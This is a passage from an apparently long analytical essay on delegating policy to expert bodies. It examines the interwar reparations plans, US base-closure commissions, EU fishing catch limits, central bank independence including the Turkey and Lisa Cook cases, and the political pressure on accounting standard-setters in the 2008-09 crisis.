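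Yee explains the protection of lenders more charitably, arguing that the advisers wanted to keep the currency stable and worried more about sudden capital flows than about Germany's incentives. That may well be true, but the design still created a bad incentive, even if the advisers didn't intend it. Ritschl himself doubts that the experts were simply foolish. He thinks the most likely explanation is that the Americans were buying time, hoping Congress would forgive the Allies' war debts, which would let the Allies drop most of their claim on Germany.

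### The Young Plan and the end of payments

Congress did not forgive the debts. By 1928 New York bankers were growing nervous about lending to Germany, and a second committee of experts, under Owen Young, sought a permanent settlement. Its plan, reported in June 1929, set annual payments below the 2.5 billion of the Dawes schedule but continued them until 1988, when France would finish paying the United States. The creditors accepted these payments as a final discharge of Germany's liabilities in the agreement that put the plan into force, which the Permanent Court of Arbitration reproduces.

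The new plan also ended transfer protection. Germany could now postpone only part of a payment, and for two years at most, so reparations now took priority over private loans. Lenders saw that their loans were less safe. The Reichsbank suffered a run on its reserves in March 1929, a large government loan failed in May, and by the end of the year Germany was cutting its budget. Foreign bond issues almost stopped, apart from one large loan connected with the plan itself. Ritschl stresses that these problems began before the Depression.

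In 1931 a banking crisis spread from Austria to Germany, and the German government warned that it might default on its private debts unless reparations changed. US President Herbert Hoover proposed a one-year moratorium on reparations and on the Allies' debts to one another. Bankers separately agreed to leave their short-term loans in Germany. A conference at Lausanne in 1932 then effectively ended reparations, 56 years ahead of schedule.

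Ritschl concludes that the Young Plan could have worked only without an international recession. He also simulates Germany paying reparations out of export surpluses in the 1920s instead of borrowing. In his model, the worst of the adjustment comes in the mid-1920s, and the slump of the early 1930s is rather mild. The model is simple, and he calls one of its main assumptions slightly awkward by modern standards. Still, it suggests that the loans delayed the worst of the adjustment until a more dangerous time.

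### A truce or an evasion?

Historians who defend the Dawes Plan compare it with what came before. Stephen Schuker, whom Yee quotes, credits the plan and the London conference with a "new political configuration" that eased the "poisoned relations between France and Germany". Yee adds that calling the plan a failure overlooks its banking reforms and the later withdrawal from the Ruhr.

Critics judge the Dawes and Young plans by how they ended. Piet Clement, also quoted by Yee, wrote that the plans "failed to take the political sting out of the reparations question". The critics' best phrase, "American reparations to Germany", comes from Schuker himself. In a second encyclopaedia entry under the same title, Matray reckons that Germany transferred 16.8 billion marks and received 44.7 billion in loans and speculative purchases of its currency. Other estimates of what Germany paid run to 20 billion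 or more, depending on what the historian counts, but on any of them foreign investors bore much of the cost. The quarrel over who should bear it continued after 1932. Accominotti, Albers and colleagues (2024) use archives from several countries to argue that Germany's difficulty in obtaining foreign currency led to struggles over the losses, both between and within creditor countries.

The truce was real, and four or five years of it were worth having after 1923. But the arrangement does badly on the four-part test once stress arrives. The Transfer Committee disappeared with the Young Plan, less than six years after it began. It kept its method until then but never had to use it in a payments crisis, because borrowed money kept supplying the foreign currency. Governments followed the schedule while the loans lasted. Germany consented, but Stresemann expected to revise the terms, and by 1930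 the far right was winning votes with a promise to repudiate the whole settlement. Governments had signed because the first committee stated no total, and American credit kept the payments going. The second committee set a total just as that credit was drying up, which left little that experts could do.

### Closing American bases

American politicians already agreed much more closely on the goal when they handed base closures to experts. Most accepted that the military owned more bases than it needed, but hardly any wanted to lose a base at home. In 1977 Congress had required the Pentagon to complete long studies before any large closure, and opponents could challenge the studies in court. Large closures then effectively stopped, according to *Excess Military Infrastructure and the Base Realignment and Closure (BRAC) Process* (Tilghman, 2025).

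In 1988 Congress created an independent commission to get around this. Under a later version of the procedure, the Secretary of Defense proposed a list, government auditors checked the data, and the commission held open hearings and could change the list. The president then had to accept or reject the whole list. If he accepted it, the Pentagon had to start closing bases unless Congress rejected the whole list within 45 days. Schlossberg explains in *How Congress Cleared the Bases* that neither branch could remove a single base from the list. To save one, it had to reject the whole list and take the blame.

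If a list named 30 bases in 30 congressional districts and members could amend it, each of the 30 members could offer to protect a colleague's base in return for help with their own, and the list would soon be empty. Under the package rule, those members have nothing to trade, and some 400 other members of the House have no base at stake. A member from an affected district can loudly oppose the list and still be outvoted. Rejecting the list also requires a law, which the president who has just approved the list can veto.

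All five lists went into effect. Wilcox (2017) compiled the results, with money in billions of dollars:

| Round | Major closures | One-time cost | Annual saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 16 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| 1991 | 26 | 5.2 | 2.3 |
| 1993 | 28 | 7.5 | 2.7 |
| 1995 | 27 | 6.6 | 1.9 |
| 2005 | 24 | 35.1 | 4.0 |

That brings the total to 121 major bases. Many smaller sites also closed or shrank. In *Military Base Closures*, Lockwood (2002) counts 451 installations of all sizes in the first four rounds alone.

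In the 1995 round, President Bill Clinton followed the rule but still damaged it. The commission voted to close two large Air Force repair depots, McClellan in Sacramento and Kelly in San Antonio, which the Pentagon had wanted to shrink but keep. California and Texas were the two most populous states, and Clinton faced re-election the following year. He accepted the list, then backed a plan to have private contractors do the depots' work on the same sites, which would have saved many of the jobs. Members of Congress, including some whose own depots stood to gain the work, accused him of breaking the bargain. Congress turned down requests for further rounds in the late 1990s and did not authorise another until the end of 2001.

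That round, in 2005, was the last. Tilghman reports that the Pentagon asked for another in every budget from 2013 to 2018, that Congress declined each time, and that by May 2025 the Pentagon had not asked again. Resentment over 1995 can't explain all of this, since Congress authorized the 2005 round despite it.

Money is part of the explanation. The cost of carrying out the 2005 round rose by 67 per cent, and its expected net benefit over 20 years fell from $35.7 billion to $9.9 billion, by Wilcox's figures. The 2005 commission itself had said the Pentagon's savings were "vastly overestimated", partly because the Pentagon counted the pay of soldiers who would move to other posts. Government auditors also doubted the case for a new round. After the Pentagon declared 22 per cent of its infrastructure surplus in 2017, they replied that its analysis was not accurate enough to support a reasonable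 estimate.

The shared goal had also weakened. Tilghman notes that budgets and forces were shrinking after the Cold War during the first four rounds, but were stable or growing in 2005. In the Pentagon's 2020 review, the Navy and Marine Corps mostly had too little space. A new round still had supporters. Gould (2017) reported in *Inhofe* that a key Democrat backed the 2017 request, while the Republican senator James Inhofe called it "a bad idea". The campaign group Taxpayers for Common Sense argued for a new round in *Base Instincts* (2025).

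Outside the package procedure, Congress still defends sites one at a time. In June 2026 a House subcommittee proposed to stop changes at 41 military hospitals and clinics and to restore staff and services already cut there, according to Military Times' *Draft defense bill would halt cuts, closures of military health facilities* (2026). The Pentagon has looked for a way to avoid such opposition. ExecutiveGov's *DOW Submits Legislative Proposal to Sell Military Property to Fund Golden Dome* describes its request for power to sell military property largely on its own terms, with 14 days' notice to Congress.

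The commissions pass most of the four-part test within each round. They changed the Pentagon's lists when they disagreed with them, the government carried out the closures, and communities that lost a base mostly turned to arguing over what to do with the land. This was mainly because Congress had to accept or reject each list as a whole, and a list took effect unless Congress rejected it. The commissions do less well on survival, because each one expired after its round. Voting on the whole list could protect it once Congress had agreed to a round, but the arrangement lasted only as long as Congress was willing to create a new commission.

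### Setting catch limits in European waters

The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES) has never had such protection. Its scientists estimate the size of each fish stock and the catch it can sustain. The European Commission turns their advice into proposals, which national fisheries ministers traditionally decide on in a long meeting each December.

European Union ministers rarely renegotiate how each fish stock is shared. Since 1983 each country has received a fixed percentage of each stock, based largely on what its fleet caught in the 1970s. This settles the dispute over shares but intensifies the one over the total catch limit. A country with 20 per cent of a stock gets 2,000 tonnes from a limit of 10,000 and 2,400 tonnes from a limit of 12,000. A minister who wants to bring home more fish therefore has to raise the limit, which also gives more to every other country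 with a share of that stock but reduces later catches.

Griffin Carpenter and colleagues found in *Landing the blame* (2016) that ministers set catch limits an average of 20 per cent above the scientific advice between 2001 and 2015. About seven in ten limits exceeded the advice. Denmark and the United Kingdom gained the most extra tonnage, while Spain and Portugal gained the most in proportion to their quotas.

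A 2013 reform committed the EU to sustainable fishing rates for all its stocks by 2020. Ministers moved closer to the advice but did not consistently follow it. Britain did not consistently follow it after leaving the EU either. Cefas, the British government's marine science agency, judged that only about two in five of the limits Britain had negotiated for 2023 were consistent with ICES advice. That figure can't be compared directly with Carpenter's 20 per cent, which measures how far limits departed from the advice rather than how often.

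Ministers have a defence in some of these cases. Cod, haddock and whiting swim together, so boats catch them in the same nets. If ICES advises a zero catch of cod, following the advice strictly could close a healthy haddock fishery. The scientists have assessed the cod, but someone still has to decide how many haddock boats should stay in port to protect it.

The advice has also been criticized as too generous. Rainer Froese and colleagues argued in *Systemic failure of European fisheries management* (2025) that official assessments had repeatedly overestimated stocks and predicted recoveries that never came. If they are right, ministers sometimes set catch limits above advice that was already too high, and the gap between the two understates the overfishing.

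Mackerel move through the waters of the EU, Britain, Norway, the Faroe Islands and Iceland, which have no lasting agreement that divides the stock among all of them. From the late 2000s the fish spread north and west, and Iceland, which had previously caught very few, claimed a substantial part. Without fixed shares, the governments in several years accepted the ICES figure as the total but set national quotas that added up to much more.

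In September 2025 ICES advised a catch of no more than about 174,000 tonnes for 2026, 70 per cent less than it had advised for 2025. That December Britain, Norway, the Faroes and Iceland agreed on a total catch of about 299,000 tonnes and on their own shares of it. The total was a cut of nearly half but still exceeded the advice by more than 70 per cent. The EU was not a party to the deal and objected to it.

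ICES has existed since 1902, so it easily passes the first part of the test. Its methods have changed through scientific argument, and Froese's criticism is serious, but there is little sign that ministers dictate its figures. Its result fails the third part year after year. Acceptance is harder to judge. Fishing organisations constantly dispute the assessments, but they do so by offering other data and lobbying ministers, and governments that exceed the advice still start their bargaining from it. ICES has probably lasted partly because it is weak. A minister who can set a higher limit has little reason to abolish the scientists' role or press them to change their models, and in the mackerel dispute all five parties could keep citing the same number while arguing over who should catch less.

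## Does central bank independence show that delegation works?

Economists often cite independent central banks as the best evidence that delegation works. European ministers can ignore advice from fisheries scientists, but a central bank's interest rate decisions are binding, and most ministers cannot overrule them even though they cost borrowers money every month. Economists have a formal argument for why delegation should work, decades of inflation data, and two recent cases in which a president set out to break the arrangement.

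### Why nobody believes a promise of low inflation

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) that a government which always does what is best at the moment can end up worse off than one bound by a rule. In one of their examples, a government wants nobody to live on a flood plain, so it announces that it will build no dams there. But once people have built houses, it makes sense for the government to protect them. People foresee this, so they build. The policy is time-inconsistent, meaning that it was the best plan when the government announced it but no longer is when the time comes to carry it out.

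Robert Barro and David Gordon applied the idea to inflation in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural Rate Model* (1983). In a simple version, a policymaker wants to make this loss as small as possible:

L = ½π² + ½λ(y − k)²

Here π is inflation, which would ideally be zero, and y is the output gap, the percentage by which output exceeds its sustainable level. The policymaker would like a gap of k, perhaps because taxes and monopolies keep employment too low, and λ is the weight on output relative to inflation. Output depends only on surprises:

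y = π − πᵉ

where πᵉ is the inflation people expected when they agreed their wages. If prices rise faster than that, labour becomes cheaper in real terms and firms hire more.

Let λ be 0.5 and k be 4, and suppose everyone expects zero inflation. If the policymaker delivers zero, the loss is 4. But wages are already fixed, and for any given expectation the inflation rate that minimises the loss is

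π = λ(πᵉ + k) / (1 + λ),

which here is 1.33 per cent. Output rises by the same amount and the loss falls to 2.67. Workers notice, and next time they expect 1.33. The policymaker's best reply is then 1.78, and after that 1.93. The process stops only when people get exactly the inflation they expected. Setting πᵉ equal to π gives

π = λk = 2.

At 2 per cent, inflation is what people expected, so output returns to where it started and the loss is 6. The policymaker made the best available choice at every step, but the country ends up with inflation and no extra output.

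A government can have reason to keep its promise on inflation even without delegation. In a second paper that year, *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, Barro and Gordon let people punish a broken promise by expecting higher inflation. In the example, breaking the promise gains the government 1.33 once. If people then expect 2 per cent inflation for the following year, the government is 2 worse off that year than it would have been. It will therefore keep its promise if it gives next year more than two-thirds of the weight of this year. A government that faces an election in the spring may give next year less weight than that and break its promise.

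### A banker who dislikes inflation more than voters do

To solve this problem, Kenneth Rogoff proposed in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985) that society appoint a central banker with a lower λ than its own. A banker with a λ of 0.1 produces inflation of 0.4 per cent instead of 2, again with no loss of output in a normal year.

The cost appears when something goes wrong. Suppose a shock, such as a jump in oil prices, cuts output by s points after wages are fixed, and the bank sees it before choosing inflation. Inflation is then λk + λs/(1 + λ), and the output gap is −s/(1 + λ). For a shock of 3 points:

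| Banker's λ | Inflation in a normal year | Inflation after the shock | Output gap after the shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (society's own) | 2.0 | 3.0 | −2.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | −2.7 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −3.0 |

The strict banker allows a deeper slump than society would choose, but with these numbers and society's own weights, the strict banker is still the better one until the shock reaches about 8.5 points. Rogoff proved that the best appointee cares more about inflation than society does but still gives output some weight. Susanne Lohmann (1992), in *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy*, suggested letting the government override the banker but attaching a penalty, so that it would do so only in extreme cases. Similarly, British law allows the Treasury to give the Bank of England directions on monetary policy in extreme economic circumstances, but the Treasury needs Parliament's approval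 to keep them in force.

Two objections challenge the model itself. Alan Blinder, a former vice-chairman of the US Federal Reserve, wrote in *Central Banking in Theory and Practice* (1998) that the central bankers he knew were not trying to push output above its sustainable level. That would make k zero and leave no inflation bias for delegation to correct. Bennett McCallum argued in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central-Bank Independence* (1995) that delegation only relocates the problem, because a government tempted to break a promise about inflation will also be tempted to break its promise to leave the bank alone. McCallum's objection is more damaging to the case for expert bodies in general, because it means that a delegation is only as credible as whatever stops the government from reversing it.

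### What the data can show

The best-known evidence is Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers's *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (1993), which scored the legal independence of central banks in 16 rich countries and compared it with economic results from 1955 to 1988. Inflation averaged about 3 per cent in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent banks, and 7.6 and 8.5 per cent in New Zealand and Spain, which had the least independent. Independence had no visible relation to growth or unemployment, so it seemed to lower inflation without doing economic harm.

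Sixteen countries make a small sample, and the pattern weakens in larger ones. Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti (1992) studied 72 countries in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*. Legal independence was associated with low inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones, where how often the governor was replaced predicted inflation better. Jeroen Klomp and Jakob de Haan found no general relationship between independence and inflation in more than 100 countries from 1980 to 2005. However, Ana Carolina Garriga and Cesar Rodriguez (2020), in *More Effective Than We Thought*, found that legal independence lowered inflation in 118 developing countries, with a larger effect in democracies.

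*When Does Policy Reform Work?* (2008), by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues, may explain some of the disagreement. They found that making a central bank independent reduced inflation mainly in countries with moderate limits on rulers' power. Where the limits were strong, policy was already fairly good, and where they were weak, rulers ignored the new law. This fits Hanretty and Koop's finding that the rule of law matters more to an agency's freedom than its statute does. Acemoglu and colleagues also found signs that some governments that lost control of monetary policy spent more instead.

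Adam Posen argued in *Why Central Bank Independence Does Not Cause Low Inflation* (1993) that countries where a politically powerful financial sector opposes inflation both keep inflation low and protect their central banks. On this view, laws granting independence reflect that opposition and do not themselves cause low inflation. Germany is the usual example because its voters remembered the hyperinflation of 1923, although the Allied occupiers set up the Bundesbank's independent predecessor before West Germany existed.

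Sudden changes in central bank independence help separate its effect from that of a nation's attitude to inflation, which does not change overnight. Mark Spiegel of the San Francisco Fed reported in 1998 that investors' long-term inflation expectations, judged from bond prices, fell by roughly half a percentage point when the British government unexpectedly gave the Bank of England control of interest rates in May 1997. So investors, at least, thought the institution mattered. This is good evidence, but only about one country with strong courts and a government that had just won a landslide.

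### Turkey

Turkey's parliament made the central bank independent in 2001, after a banking crisis, and inflation fell from nearly 70 per cent that year to single figures by 2004. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan believed that high interest rates cause inflation, whereas most economists think they reduce it. In 2018 he gained the power to appoint and replace governors by decree. This change weakened the bank's independence, and he began using the power the following summer.

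| Month | Event | Policy rate (%) | Annual inflation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Erdoğan dismisses Murat Çetinkaya | 24 | 16.7 |
| November 2020 | Erdoğan dismisses Murat Uysal | 10.25 | 14.0 |
| March 2021 | Erdoğan dismisses Naci Ağbal | 19 | 16.2 |
| October 2022 | Inflation peaks under Şahap Kavcıoğlu | 10.5 | 85.5 |
| May 2024 | Second peak, under Fatih Karahan | 50 | 75.5 |

Ağbal lost his job two days after raising the rate to 19 per cent. The lira fell by as much as 15 per cent when markets opened that Monday. His successor began cutting the rate that September while inflation was rising, and by the end of 2022 anyone who could get a bank loan was paying back far less in real terms than they had borrowed.

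The pandemic and the war in Ukraine raised prices everywhere, so the dismissals did not cause all of Turkey's inflation. But inflation in the euro area peaked at 10.6 per cent. Brazil, which has a far worse inflation record than the euro area, gave its central bank legal autonomy a month before Ağbal's dismissal. The bank raised its rate from 2 to 13.75 per cent, and inflation peaked at about 12. A comparison of two countries cannot isolate the effect of the dismissals, but Turkey's inflation peaked more than 70 points higher than Brazil's, and bad luck alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

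The Turkish central bank kept its statutory duty to pursue price stability and its official inflation target of 5 per cent throughout. It passes the survival test on paper but fails the other three. Households that doubted its authority moved their savings into dollars and gold. After the 2023 election, Erdoğan let new governors raise the interest rate to 50 per cent. Inflation was still around 31 per cent at the end of 2025, so the change did not quickly restore confidence in the bank's policy.

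### The attempt to remove Lisa Cook

The United States has much stronger courts than Turkey, and its central bank's independence has depended on them since August 2025. That month William Pulte, head of the federal housing finance agency, accused Lisa Cook, one of the Federal Reserve's seven governors, of claiming two homes at once as her main residence to get better mortgage terms. The alleged claims dated from 2021, before she joined the Fed. Within half an hour of the accusation, President Donald Trump, who wanted lower interest rates, demanded that she resign, and five days later he announced her dismissal. No president had tried to fire a Fed governor before. Cook denied the charge and sued, and in September a district judge ordered that she stay in office while the case continued.

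The law allows a president to remove a governor only "for cause". In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the government argued that courts could not review the president's judgment of cause, and that any concern about an official's integrity would qualify. Cook argued that private conduct before taking office could never qualify. The Supreme Court decided the case on 29 June by five votes to four, and Chief Justice John Roberts rejected both positions. He required cause to meet a "substantial threshold", which depends partly on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it bears on the governor's work. The president must also tell a governor the charges and allow a reply before deciding. Without these limits, Roberts reasoned, a president could use any alleged misstep as a pretext, and governors would have that in mind when they voted.

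On the same day, in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court struck down similar protection from removal for the commissioners who run the Federal Trade Commission, the competition and consumer regulator, and overruled a precedent from 1935. Roberts wrote both opinions. He treated the Fed as different because it follows in the tradition of the First and Second Banks of the United States, which Congress had placed beyond presidential control. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), the Fed is for now the only exception to the rule that a president can dismiss senior executive officers at will. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, dissenting, saw a "serious tension" between the two rulings.

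An expert agency founded in this century has no eighteenth-century predecessor. Even the U.S. central bank's early predecessors did not last. Congress let the First Bank's charter expire in 1811. In 1832 President Andrew Jackson vetoed the renewal of the Second Bank's charter, and he then easily won re-election.

The ruling left open whether Cook had done anything wrong. Trump called it "strictly procedural" and promised further action, according to Khaleej Times' *US Supreme Court rejects Trump's unprecedented bid to fire Fed's Cook* (2026). In October he set up a committee of inquiry to supply the missing procedure, made up of his chief economic adviser, Kevin Hassett, and two other officials he had chosen. Cook's lawyers at first welcomed a chance to clear her name, The Straits Times' *Trump renews bid to fire Fed’s Cook with fresh White House inquiry* reported. In November the White House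 warned that the committee might hold her absence against her. It also moved the closed hearing from early November to 14 December, and both sides asked the district judge to pause the lawsuit, according to Raw Story's *Trump sics ‘committee of inquiry’ on Lisa Cook* (2026). Later in November Cook's lawyers said that she would not attend. In a letter quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Federal Reserve’s Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026), her lawyer called the panel a façade for a decision already made. Cook was still a governor in late November.

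Pressure has not produced the lower rates Trump wanted. The Fed raised its rate in September 2026 under Kevin Warsh, whom Trump had appointed chairman in May. On 28 October it held the rate at 3.75 to 4 per cent by ten votes to two, with Cook one of the two who wanted another rise, according to *Fed-Gouverneurin Lisa Cook* (2026), from a German investor site. Nobody can say how the members would have voted without the pressure. Some may have softened, and others may have leaned towards higher rates to prove they were not giving in.

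Politicians as well as judges have protected the Fed. The Justice Department opened a criminal investigation of Warsh's predecessor, Jerome Powell, over the cost of renovating two buildings. It dropped the case after a Republican senator threatened to block Trump's nominee to replace him, according to WDIY's *Supreme Court says Fed's Lisa Cook can stay in her job* (2026). Powell has apparently chosen to stay on as an ordinary governor, which denies Trump another vacancy. So far the Fed has kept its powers and used them. But that record would have been different if one Supreme Court justice had voted the other way, and a second dismissal would probably bring the question of cause back to the same nine justices.

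### One target, one instrument

Guy Debelle and Stanley Fischer distinguished instrument independence from goal independence in *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?* (1994). They thought a central bank should have only instrument independence, because in a democracy elected politicians should choose the goal. Britain's division of labour between Chancellor and committee follows this closely. The American division is looser, because Congress has told the Fed to pursue maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates without ranking them, and the Fed itself decided in 2012 that stable prices meant 2 per cent inflation. American critics who say that unelected officials are choosing the goal therefore have a better case than British ones.

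Few other expert bodies could copy even the British version. A statistics office publishes inflation every month, so anyone can see within a year or two whether the bank is missing its target, while a food-safety agency may have to wait decades to learn whether it set a limit correctly. A central bank also earns its own income, mostly interest on the bonds it holds, so a hostile legislature cannot easily cut off its funding. And for most of the period covered by the favourable studies, it had one main instrument, a short-term interest rate that applies to the whole country. Members of Congress could trade favours over army bases, but they could not bargain for different interest rates in different states.

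A single interest rate still creates winners and losers. If it rises by 3 percentage points, a family with a £200,000 variable-rate mortgage pays about £6,000 more a year, while a retired couple with £50,000 in savings may gain £1,500. Olivier Coibion and colleagues found in *Innocent Bystanders?* (2017) that unexpected rate rises in the United States since 1980 had increased inequality in income and spending. Loosening policy also has unequal effects. After 2008 central banks bought bonds on a huge scale, which pushed up the price of financial assets, and the Bank of England acknowledged in 2012 that the richest 5 per cent of British households held 40 per cent of such assets outside pension funds. The Bank argued, however, that most people would have been worse off without the purchases, because the recession would have been deeper.

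Central bankers usually answer that elected governments can correct the distribution through taxes and benefits. That is true, but the bank acts without waiting to see whether they do. Paul Tucker would not let unelected bodies make large distributional choices, and it is hard to see how monetary policy passes that test in a severe slump. Rogoff's model already contains such a choice. A pensioner on a fixed income would like a central banker with a λ near zero, and a bricklayer who loses his job in every recession would like a much higher one. Appointing the strict banker lowers inflation for both of them, but the bricklayer is hurt more when a shock comes.

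## What happened to accounting and bank capital standards in financial crises?

Published inflation figures show how well a central bank is doing, but bank safety has no such outside measure. Supervisors usually judge it by a ratio:

capital ratio = capital / risk-weighted assets

Capital is roughly what shareholders would have left if a bank sold everything and paid its debts. Risk-weighted assets are the bank's loans and investments, with risky ones counted in full and safer ones at a discount. Accounting standards largely determine the amount of capital, while supervisors choose the risk weights and the minimum ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets. A government that wants weak banks to pass can therefore keep the minimum unchanged and press the experts to measure capital or risk differently.

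### Who writes the rules

The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), a private body in London, writes the accounting standards that most countries outside the United States use. It cannot impose them. The European Union has required its listed companies to follow them since 2005, but a new standard applies there only after the European Commission endorses it, with technical advice from the advisory group EFRAG. The Commission can also endorse a standard without some of its passages (a "carve-out"), as it did in 2004 with IAS 39, the standard for financial instruments.

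In the United States another private body, the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), writes the standards. Its authority comes from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the markets. Congress can overrule both by passing a law.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central bankers and bank supervisors, sets international capital rules. Its decisions have no legal force, as the committee states in *Governors and Heads of Supervision welcome progress to implement Basel III* (2026), so each member has to write them into its own rules. The G20 governments created the Financial Stability Board (FSB) in April 2009 to coordinate bodies like this one and to check whether countries did what they had agreed to do.

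### A market loss of 3

Suppose a bank has risk-weighted assets of 100 and capital of 9, and the minimum is 8% of risk-weighted assets. The securities it holds for trading then fall in market value by 3. Under fair-value accounting, also known as marking to market, the bank must record them at the current price, so its capital drops to 6, below the minimum. It can try to raise 2 from investors during a panic, or it can shrink. Capital of 6 supports risk-weighted assets of only 75, so shrinking would mean getting rid of a quarter of them.

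Now suppose the bank is allowed to reclassify the securities as loans that it intends to keep. It then carries them at roughly what they cost and writes them down only if it expects borrowers to default. If the reclassification takes effect from a date before the price fell, the loss does not count and capital stays at 9, even though the securities would still sell for only the lower price.

### October 2008

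After Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, European banks faced large write-downs of this kind. According to Accountancy Age's *Europe battles over fair value carve out*, French officials led a push for the EU to carve out part of the fair-value rules, while other member states resisted. "This is politics, not accounting," one insider complained. The IASB tried to meet the critics partway by explaining that fair value did not mean the price in a distressed sale, and that a company could use its own forecasts of future cash flows when a market was inactive.

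The politicians had a reasonable argument about equal treatment, because American rules already let banks move assets out of the trading category in rare circumstances and the international rules did not. On 7 October EU finance ministers called for an end to such differences between American and European banks, in conclusions that Mondo Visione reproduces. The Accountant reported that the IASB feared the EU would write its own exemption if the board did not act quickly.

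The IASB's trustees let it skip its usual public consultation. Notes of the board's meeting, in IAS Plus' *Reclassification of Financial Instruments Under IAS 39*, record the objection that copying only the American permission to reclassify would not create equal treatment, because American banks that reclassified an asset also had to follow American rules for writing it down. The board nevertheless published the change on 13 October. EFRAG also skipped public consultation and endorsed the change the next day, according to its *IAS 39 and IFRS 7 Amendments*. By 16 October the European Commission had written the change into EU law, in a regulation where it declared that the financial crisis counted as a "rare" circumstance. Banks could backdate a reclassification to 1 July, and so remove losses from a quarter that had already ended.

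Sir David Tweedie, the IASB's chairman, almost resigned over the pressure, according to Compliance Week. Even after the concession, the Commission asked for three more changes later that month, according to IAS Plus' *EC asks IASB to amend IAS 39* (2008). One would have let banks also reclassify assets that they had chosen to carry at fair value. In November the IASB had to clarify the effective date of its rushed amendment. European politicians then pressed for a timetable to replace IAS 39, and the board sped up part of its review, according to The Accountant's *IFRS users could have a new financial instruments classification*. When the first part of the replacement appeared in November 2009, the Commission put off endorsing it, and European companies did not have to use the finished standard until 2018.

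### Spring 2009

In February 2009 FASB announced that it would not issue guidance on fair value until the end of the second quarter, according to a congressional chronology, *Mark to Market Timeline of Events*. The American Bankers Association, the US Chamber of Commerce and other industry groups wanted guidance sooner, and a House subcommittee held a hearing on 12 March.

FASB's chairman, Robert Herz, told members of Congress that many investors found fair values more relevant, timely and comparable than the alternatives (FASB 2009). But Randy Neugebauer, a Texas Republican, said, "Don't make us tell you what to do, just do it." A former SEC chairman quoted the remark in the Washington Post, and the finance executives' association FEI (2009) repeated it. Paul Kanjorski, the Democrat who chaired the hearing, warned that Congress would act if the standard-setters did not. Compliance Week reported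 that Herz and the SEC's acting chief accountant promised guidance within three weeks.

FASB published its proposals four days later and adopted them on 2 April, after little more than two weeks of consultation, according to *Concerns over political influence overshadow FASB's changes to fair value*. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2009) told its clients that companies could use the changes for the quarter that had just ended. One change gave guidance on when a market had become so inactive that recent trades were a poor guide to value. Another changed how banks recorded a lasting fall in the value of a bond. Previously the whole fall reduced their profits, but under the new rule only the part that reflected expected defaults did. American supervisors generally ignored the rest when they calculated capital. If 1 of the example bank's loss of 3 came from expected defaults, its capital would fall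 to 8 and it would still meet the minimum.

That month the IASB issued *Request for views on FASB FSPs* (2009) to seek opinions on the American changes. European ministers had demanded parity with the United States in October, and six months later the American rules had changed again.

Both boards kept their powers, and companies continued to follow their standards. They fail the second part of the four-part test because each changed its method under threat and on a timetable set by others. FASB did better than the IASB in one respect, because it gave critics two weeks to object.

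### Were the prices wrong?

Kanjorski argued that marking to market made the crisis worse. When one bank sells a quarter of its assets to restore its capital ratio, it pushes down the price of similar assets at other banks, which then have to sell too. In a market with hardly any buyers, the last sale price may reflect only the seller's desperation.

Later evidence partly supports this argument. Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig found in *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008* (2018) that top-rated American mortgage securities issued before the crash, excluding those from government-backed agencies, had lost an average of only 2.3 per cent by 2013. Many had traded at far deeper discounts during the panic. A bank that could hold them for five years was probably right to think their market price was too low.

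A bank may need cash before its bonds mature. Silicon Valley Bank, a California lender, carried most of its bonds at cost because it intended to keep them. By the end of 2022, rising interest rates had cut their market value by about $15 billion, almost as much as the bank's entire equity of about $16 billion. Almost none of these bonds were likely to default. The loss appeared in the notes to the accounts but did not reduce the bank's capital ratio. When depositors ran in March 2023, the bank had to find cash, and its bonds could raise only their market value.

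Governments could also have given banks relief without changing the accounts. A supervisor can apply a prudential filter, which leaves an unrealised loss in the published accounts but excludes it from the capital ratio. Investors still see the loss, and the supervisor openly takes responsibility for not counting it. The drawback is that banks have less reason to deal early with losses that don't affect their ratios. But a public authority still decides how much leniency banks deserve. In 2008 and 2009, politicians who wanted looser bank supervision got it instead from accountants, whose job was to inform investors.

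### Who used the change

About a third of 219 European banks made extensive use of the October amendment in their 2008 accounts. On average they moved assets worth 3.9 per cent of their total assets, or 131 per cent of their equity. For a bank with the average amount, a 10 per cent fall in price that it no longer had to record would have equalled about 13 per cent of its equity. The audit firm Mazars found in *Widespread use of the amendment to IAS 39* that eleven of the twelve banks it examined had used the option, moving about €300 billion of assets and avoiding €13.5 billion of losses. The two shares probably differ because the banks in the two samples differed in size.

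Bischof, Brüggemann and Daske (2012), in *Fair value reclassifications of financial assets during the financial crisis*, studied listed banks worldwide that used the international standards. They concluded that banks reclassified assets to avoid recording losses and, ultimately, to avoid the costs of intervention by supervisors. In the 2014 version, they reported that banks were more likely to reclassify if they faced tight capital restrictions and if their supervisors had no prudential filters. One would expect this pattern if banks were reclassifying to protect their capital ratios rather than because they had changed their minds about keeping the assets.

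Bischof, Brüggemann and Daske (2023) found in *Asset Reclassifications and Bank Recapitalization During the Financial Crisis* that reclassification raised banks' capital only temporarily and ranked low among the ways they rebuilt it. It was attractive because existing shareholders did not have to give up any control. A few months of relief may still have mattered to a bank that would otherwise have failed in November 2008, and we can't know what would have happened that winter without the amendment. But the IASB lost a good deal of its credibility by providing that relief.

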